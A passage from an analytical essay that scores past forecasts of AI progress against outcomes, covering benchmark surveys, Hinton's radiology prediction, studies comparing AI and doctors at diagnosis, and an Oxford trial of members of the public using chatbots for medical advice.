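| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better large language models (LLMs) drove all four results in the table, so the misses were not independent. A forecaster who misjudged LLMs in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. Still, forecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts for MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The review reports that AI experts and superforecasters both put very little probability on scores as high as AI achieved. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

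Over all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual participants failed to beat either the "no change" baseline or the trend baseline. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. The institute points out that the questions favored the baselines, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

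Participants overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were not a cross-section of opinion. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The results, as the research group Epoch AI reported them, were:

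| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
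| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, although the FrontierMath figure overstates their accuracy. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave 40%, which was almost exactly right. The error on OSWorld doubled when Epoch AI revised the result it had first recorded from 66.3% to 72.6%.

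The largest miss in dollars was on revenue. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and some forecasters may have confused it with the total for the year. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly had the annualized figure in mind and only two clearly had the yearly total. Part of the error came from the starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct value for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The outdated starting value therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

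Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual value. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified.

The survey also covered the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cyberattacks would rise during 2025, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than guessing 50% on all three, mostly because forecasters doubted that chatbots could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April, so a fourth question on that rating never resolved.

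AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. Entries closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. As of early December, the forecasts had not been fully scored because the year had not ended.

### Early results from the LEAP panel

LEAP has a much shorter record, but some of its forecasts for 2026 already look low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

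That overstates the surprise a little, because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the institute's post. The forecast of 14% means about two correct answers and the actual 33% means five, so the forecast was too low by about three problems. When the experts made their forecasts, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved two that no model had solved before.

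The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon on software tasks also looks too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the panel's predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. Even on METR's slowest trend, the horizon would have passed the experts' 3.4 hours within about four weeks.

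METR released its next large round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

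The new tasks make it harder to resolve forecasts about the old ones. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market that copies a question from the 2026 AI Digest survey, will resolve on the new set if METR releases a "clear successor" whose tasks are comparably difficult at the same length. Somebody will have to decide whether the November tasks qualify, and it isn't obvious how to compare difficulty even within the old set. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

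The panel also forecast the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of seven problems in mathematics. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered this question in August and September 2025, and Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. If the question resolves as true, the Brier score for the 2040 forecast is 0.16, which is respectable. The score would be the same if the proof had come in December 2039, so a good score on a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can leave out a large error about timing.

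### Do test scores outrun forecasts while the world lags?

People often sum up this record by saying that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect but affects the world more slowly than they expect. Prieto said his Metaculus results were consistent with that picture, then gave reasons to doubt it.

Forecasters underestimated AI test scores in the XPT, Steinhardt's experiment, the 2022 survey and LEAP's first results. The AI Digest forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from early 2025, has AI surpassing people at a broad range of mental work by 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers graded themselves in February 2026 and found progress running at about two-thirds of the pace they had predicted. But by November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI development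 was moving about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* put this several months ahead of the scenario. Overall, the results suggest that people who expected slow or moderate progress underestimated test scores, while people who expected very fast progress came closer and sometimes predicted too much.

The evidence that the world lags behind forecasts is weaker. Several of the measures that Metaculus forecasters overestimated have little to do with AI's usefulness. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of new research papers over periods of about six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the Metaculus questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The XPT's clearest overestimates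 outside AI were about hydrogen and carbon capture. The remaining evidence is that AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern about AI, which doesn't measure its usefulness either.

AI's effects on the world have not always lagged behind forecasts. The AI Digest group was probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other panel, yet it predicted only about half of what three companies earned. Revenue is evidence of an effect because customers don't usually pay $30 billion a year for something that makes no difference to their work.

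But revenue is a poor guide to whether expert advice has improved or become cheaper. A hospital that pays for an AI system adds to the total whether or not its patients recover faster, and a programmer's subscription counts the same as a patient's. Rising revenue also means customers are paying AI companies more in total, which can happen even if everyone has access to a free chatbot but isn't evidence that they do.

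The best evidence that AI does worse at real work than on tests comes from measurements inside companies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. AI agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In May, a model had already reached an estimated 80% success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

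Naam's evidence shows that a benchmark result overstates performance on messier work. But OpenAI's success rate on real work still doubled within the year, and that may understate the improvement, because employees could have handed over harder tasks as the models got better. Few forecasts apart from scenarios such as *AI 2027* put numbers on this kind of work beforehand, so there is little to score.

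### Which questions get scored

Early scoring can make forecasters look too cautious. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve as soon as AI did. Had AI failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and forecasts of 2024 or 2025 would not yet have been scored as wrong. Both LEAP questions have a similar bias because they are about the best result so far, which can only rise. By May 2026, a forecast for December could be shown to be too low, but not too high. With 134 of the XPT's 172 questions still open, its record on AI may look different when the next group resolves in 2030.

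Some of those questions will again depend on a person's judgment. One of them will count artificial general intelligence as existing by 2030 if the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The AI Digest survey had a conflict of interest, because Eli Lifland, who decided how its questions resolved and chose the scoring method, had also made forecasts. The AI Futures Project says he kept his name off the leaderboard for that reason.

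Accuracy on short-term questions has so far not helped identify who is right about the long term. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what the next year's scores would lead to, even though they agreed about the scores themselves.

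The benchmarks are a further source of bias. Organizers like questions that a computer can mark because these resolve quickly and without argument. METR designed its main task set so that software could check the answers, and found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work. Developers also find it easiest to improve models by trial and reward when a computer can check each attempt, so AI often improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. A good forecasting record on such questions is therefore better evidence of skill at predicting progress in coding and mathematics than in medical advice or tutoring.

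## Did AI match doctors when it was predicted to?

The best-known forecast about AI and doctors has just passed its final deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made it in 2016 at a Toronto conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. *Is the singularity near*, a page on a website about MRI, quotes the rest of his remarks most fully. "People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would outperform radiologists within five years because it would learn from far more scans than any person could. He added, "It might be ten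 years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took the outer limit to be November 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction about scans from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, regulators and insurers work, which was outside it. Gans recalls that the argument seemed compelling at the time and that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

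### The advice about training

The advice turned out badly. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist who says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. Gans quotes a lower average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, but that figure is probably for 2024. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

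A radiology residency takes five or six years. If programs had stopped admitting residents in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in about 2022, and today's shortage would be much worse. Some students did stay away. Robert Wachter reports in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020. By 2024 the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

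None of this shows whether AI can read scans, because many of these jobs would have survived even if the software were perfect. Medicare, for example, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. That count doesn't show whether AI has matched doctors either, because most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a system built to detect arm fractures found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because nobody had trained it on that bone.

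In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and himself "way early". He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and spent his days reading scans. He also hadn't expected cheaper readings to lead to so many more scans. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans.

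In that interview Hinton remembered predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. But his 2016 claim was the weaker one that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and it should be tested separately.

### Does AI read scans as well as a radiologist?

Knowable Magazine says radiologists now have a "silicon-based colleague" that matches or exceeds their performance. Some of the strongest advocates of autonomous medical AI are less sure. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, they made an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Whether AI matches radiologists depends on the type of scan and on how much of the radiologist's job the test covers.

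**Brain arteries.** *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) describes an unusually fair comparison, in which researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran an algorithm on 3,856 routine CT scans of brain arteries and hid its alerts from the radiologists. The algorithm found 84.6% of the aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery wall), and the radiologists found 71.8%. But 92.7% of the radiologists' positive findings were correct, compared with 78.2% of the algorithm's. These percentages fit a total of 195 aneurysms, with the algorithm finding 165 and raising 46 false alarms, and the radiologists finding 140 and raising 11. Which did better depends on how much harm a missed aneurysm does compared with a needless follow-up. Specialists reviewed only the scans on which the two disagreed, so the totals leave out any aneurysm that both missed.

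An AI model for reading prostate MRIs had an AUC of 89% on scans from outside its training data, according to Hall (2026) in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*. This means that, given a random scan with cancer and a random scan without, the model rates the one with cancer as more suspicious 89% of the time. The physician Yusuf Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* that such models can match experts across countries, but that their performance collapses when a hospital's scans are poor.

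Researchers compared how well AI and clinicians use MRI scans to measure the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. They followed 27,382 patients for a median of 5.6 years, during which 3,458 died. The AI measurements predicted the deaths slightly better than the clinicians' did, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds*, and took two or three seconds instead of about 13 minutes. Deaths are a better standard for judging the measurements than another doctor's opinion. But this was only one measurement, and a radiologist would look for much else in the same scan.

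**Mammograms.** Breast screening has the largest randomized trials. They show excellent results for radiologists working with AI, but they don't show how AI would have done alone. Wachter describes a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women in which AI assessed each mammogram first. If it looked benign, one radiologist signed it off instead of the usual two. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) gives a gain of about 30% from a trial of more than 100,000 women, most likely the same trial after more women had enrolled. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) concluded that general-purpose chatbots were not yet a substitute for purpose-built mammography software.

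In November 2026 the radiology software company Mosaic Clinical Technologies published *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, which reports results for models that examine entire CT scans and X-rays and draft reports. It covers 237,905 exams and 50 conditions. On average the models increased the number of expert-confirmed findings by about 40%, and their drafts had clinically significant errors about as often as the radiologists' original reports, or less often. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Hinton's claim. However, the company has an interest in the result, and the 40% figure counts the findings the models added without subtracting those they missed.

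Chatbots do worse on scans that experts chose for their difficulty. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 such cases to four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. GPT-5 scored 45% on MRI, 31% on X-rays and 22% on CT, far below the radiologists on all three.

Within about three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Whether it passed the trainees is unclear. Datta and colleagues give the trainees' overall score as 45%, but the trainees' scores by type of scan (57%, 58% and 53%) can't average to that. They imply about 56%, which would put the trainees ahead of Gemini.

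The laboratory's 2026 version has 200 cases. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The leading model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. The remaining gap is mostly due to the radiologists' better judgment about when to hand a case to someone else, which matters a great deal if nobody is checking the model's answers.

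Hinton has said that his five-year date was wrong. By his ten-year deadline, he was right about some single tasks. For the whole job of reading whatever scan comes in, the evidence is a vendor's study in which AI did well and a set of hard cases on which it did not do well.

### Diagnosis from written cases

AI has done much better against doctors when the case comes as text. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before answering. They began with 143 detailed accounts of puzzling patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Researchers have used such cases to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. An early version, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Memorization doesn't seem to explain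 this, because the model scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a gap small enough to be chance.

They then took the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three stages of each visit, o1 and two experienced internal-medicine doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists and almost never guessed correctly which came from a machine. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each doctor contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

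| Stage of the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admitted to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better doctor, but by admission it was right for only two more. The hospital's staff had not tidied up the records for the test, and Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, considered o1's performance on such records the main result. "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," he said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

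The doctors in this comparison worked from the same text as o1 and could not see, hear or examine the patients. That is a fair test of reasoning from a record, but it leaves out much of what an emergency room doctor would use. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency staff often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now and who can go home. On another set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

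A Microsoft study found a wider gap between AI and doctors, but its comparison was less fair. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's cases into a game. The player sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, before naming the disease. Another AI model holds the case file and reveals only what the player asks for. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who argue, including one whose job is to object to expensive tests.

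Twenty-one general doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly and spent an average of $2,963 per case on visits and tests. MAI-DxO got about 80% right for $2,396 in a low-cost setting and 85.5% for $7,184 in its most accurate setting. OpenAI's o3 model without the imaginary panel got 78.6% right for $7,850, so the panel reduced spending a lot but improved accuracy only a little.

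The doctors could not use search engines, chatbots or any other outside source of medical information. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for the ban, because the published answers were online. But a family doctor who sees a patient with a rare tumor looks things up and refers the patient to a specialist, and these doctors could do neither. Their score of 19.9% is therefore very weak evidence of what happens to such a patient in practice. None of the 56 patients was healthy, so the study also could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

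Everyday complaints are a better guide to ordinary care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study in which AI and doctors gave different advice in 199 cases of common acute illness. In 111 of those cases, the doctor, the AI or both gave inadequate or potentially harmful advice. The doctor's advice was worse in 71 of them and the AI's in 40.

### Deciding what to do next

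A correct diagnosis still leaves the question of treatment. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 doctors worked through five written cases based on real patients and answered questions about the next steps. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 and half had only conventional resources. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview. The median scores, using a marking scheme that 25 expert physicians had helped to develop, were:

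- doctors with conventional resources, 34%
- doctors with GPT-4, 41%
- GPT-4 alone, 42%
- o1-preview alone, 89%

The jump from 42% to 89% between two generations of models is very large, but five cases is a small sample. Giving points for each sensible step may also favor a system that writes long, complete answers over a busy doctor who writes a few lines.

In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, the physician Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better at fitting treatment to the patient. He describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave it untreated, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure and watched a friend suffer through radiation, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons is right that a marking scheme with set answers can't measure this skill. But he offers no test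 in which doctors did better, and a patient could also tell a chatbot about his friend's experience.

All of these scores are for old models. Brodeur and colleagues posted their first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in December 2024, and OpenAI had replaced o1 by the time *Science* published the work in April 2026. None of the comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI was testing in November 2026. The hard-scan test comes closest, with Claude Fable 5.

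### AI alone, or a doctor with AI?

If AI gives better answers than doctors, a doctor who checks those answers might make them worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House adviser, argues this with three co-authors in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports their prediction that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for cognitive medical tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

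*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, published in Medical Economics in 2026, relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The meta-analysis found that combining people and AI improved results when people were better at the task, but that adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. The essay's co-authors include the investor Vinod Khosla, who has money in OpenAI and in the online clinic Curai Health, and his son Neal, who runs Curai. The essay discloses these interests. The investment firm Khosla Ventures republished its opening.

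Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *f* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *r* of its correct answers. Together they are right in

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

of cases. Take a doctor who catches 30% of the mistakes and overrules 5% of the correct answers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the pair reaches 82%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the pair manages only about 92%. The same doctor, behaving in the same way, stops being useful once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Emanuel makes this argument in words in Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*: the better AI gets, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be the error.

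Doctors may also get worse at catching mistakes. The Decoder cites a Polish study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths without it, with their detection rate falling from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes the opposite view and, as Emanuel and his co-authors summarize it, expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". His evidence comes largely from radiology. American clinics adopted computer-aided mammography in the 1990s, and its accuracy fell sharply in ordinary practice, whereas the Swedish trial kept radiologists involved and had very good results. Wachter is not skeptical of the technology, and in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) he even suggests that the relationship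 between doctor and patient may be less irreplaceable than physicians believe.

The two sides rely on different kinds of research. In the aneurysm study, the algorithm and the radiologists missed different aneurysms. Together they would have caught all 195 if they had accepted every correct finding, while the algorithm alone caught 165. That supports Wachter, but the radiologists never saw the algorithm's alerts, so nobody knows how many of the 46 false ones they would have believed. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong AI prediction.

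The essay's clinical evidence against pairing doctors with AI is weaker than it looks. In its starkest example, GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors who used it scored 76%. That study, probably the one Bubeck described to Gates, tested 50 doctors on six written cases. In the treatment trial, pairing lowered the score by only one point, from 42% to 41%. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. The essay dismisses it because 80 of the studies used old versions of ChatGPT, but epocrates points out that GPT-4 is old too.

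The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine, and Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in clinics. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that staff wrote down, but treatment failed just as often. Emanuel's side has the stronger argument on written diagnoses with a known answer, and Wachter has the stronger argument on scans.

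In practice the two men agree more than their exchange suggests. In May 2026 they and a colleague proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI much as governments license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

### Early, on time or late

Hinton's predicted date was too early for whole scans, even with the ten-year allowance, but roughly right for a few narrow tasks. The implied forecast about jobs has so far been wrong in direction as well as date. Wachter suspects that the US will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number reading far more scans, but that this will take several decades.

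Gates's predicted date was too late if "great medical advice" means good answers to written cases. He gave AI until 2035, but Brodeur and colleagues had posted their results two months before he went on television. Reasoning in words about a patient's history came sooner than reading scans, although scans looked easier in 2016 because deep learning was best at recognizing images. This fits the 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose largest errors were also about answering questions.

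Two forecasts are still open. In one, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division and co-wrote its diagnosis study, predicted that "in the next couple of years" models would out-diagnose the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline. Topol quoted him in early 2026, so the forecast comes due by about 2028. It is most likely to fail in radiology.

Emanuel's 2030 forecast will be harder to score because "some, maybe many" workflows doesn't set a clear threshold. If one workflow is enough, the forecast may already have been true when he made it. His essay cites a 2023 trial in which patients with diabetes used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors made the adjustments.

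## Do patients get better advice when they use AI?

In the written cases on which AI did so well against doctors, someone with medical training had already chosen the details, which patients at home have to do themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people manage this in a randomized trial at the University of Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

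### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of the five steps and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

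Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots and asked them the same two questions. On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right step in 56.3%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
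| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone chooses the right step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and its success rate was above 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, getting 43% right overall, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

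The fall from 94.9% when chatbots answered alone to under 34.5% when people used them probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a chatbot answering alone could list several and get credit for any of them. The choice of what to do next, which can determine whether someone gets to a hospital in time, allows a fairer comparison because participants and chatbots both had to pick exactly one option. The gap on that choice was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 60 for naming conditions.

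### How the right answer got lost

The chatbots' advantage disappeared in two stages, as the middle row of figures on conditions shows. A relevant condition came up in 68.6% of the chats on average, so the chatbots lost about 26 points when they had to rely on participants for the facts. Participants lost at least another 34 points between reading the chatbot's suggestions and writing down their own answers.

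Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely to see what went wrong in the first stage. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the chatbot needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with a gallstone scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

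In the second stage, participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than if participants had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The best-known example from the trial is a pair of chats about a scenario in which a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache from a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get emergency care. The other did not say how the headache began, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended lying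 down in a dark room, which could have been fatal for a real patient.

Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's leaders, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes in wording altered the advice so much. But only one of the two participants mentioned that the headache reached full force suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache started. Even without that detail, GPT-4o should have been more cautious, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

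Tests without real users predicted these failures poorly. For some conditions, the chatbots scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions, while people using them to assess the same conditions scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients played by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. Developers who rely on simulated patients could therefore miss problems that real patients will have.

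### Would newer chatbots do better?

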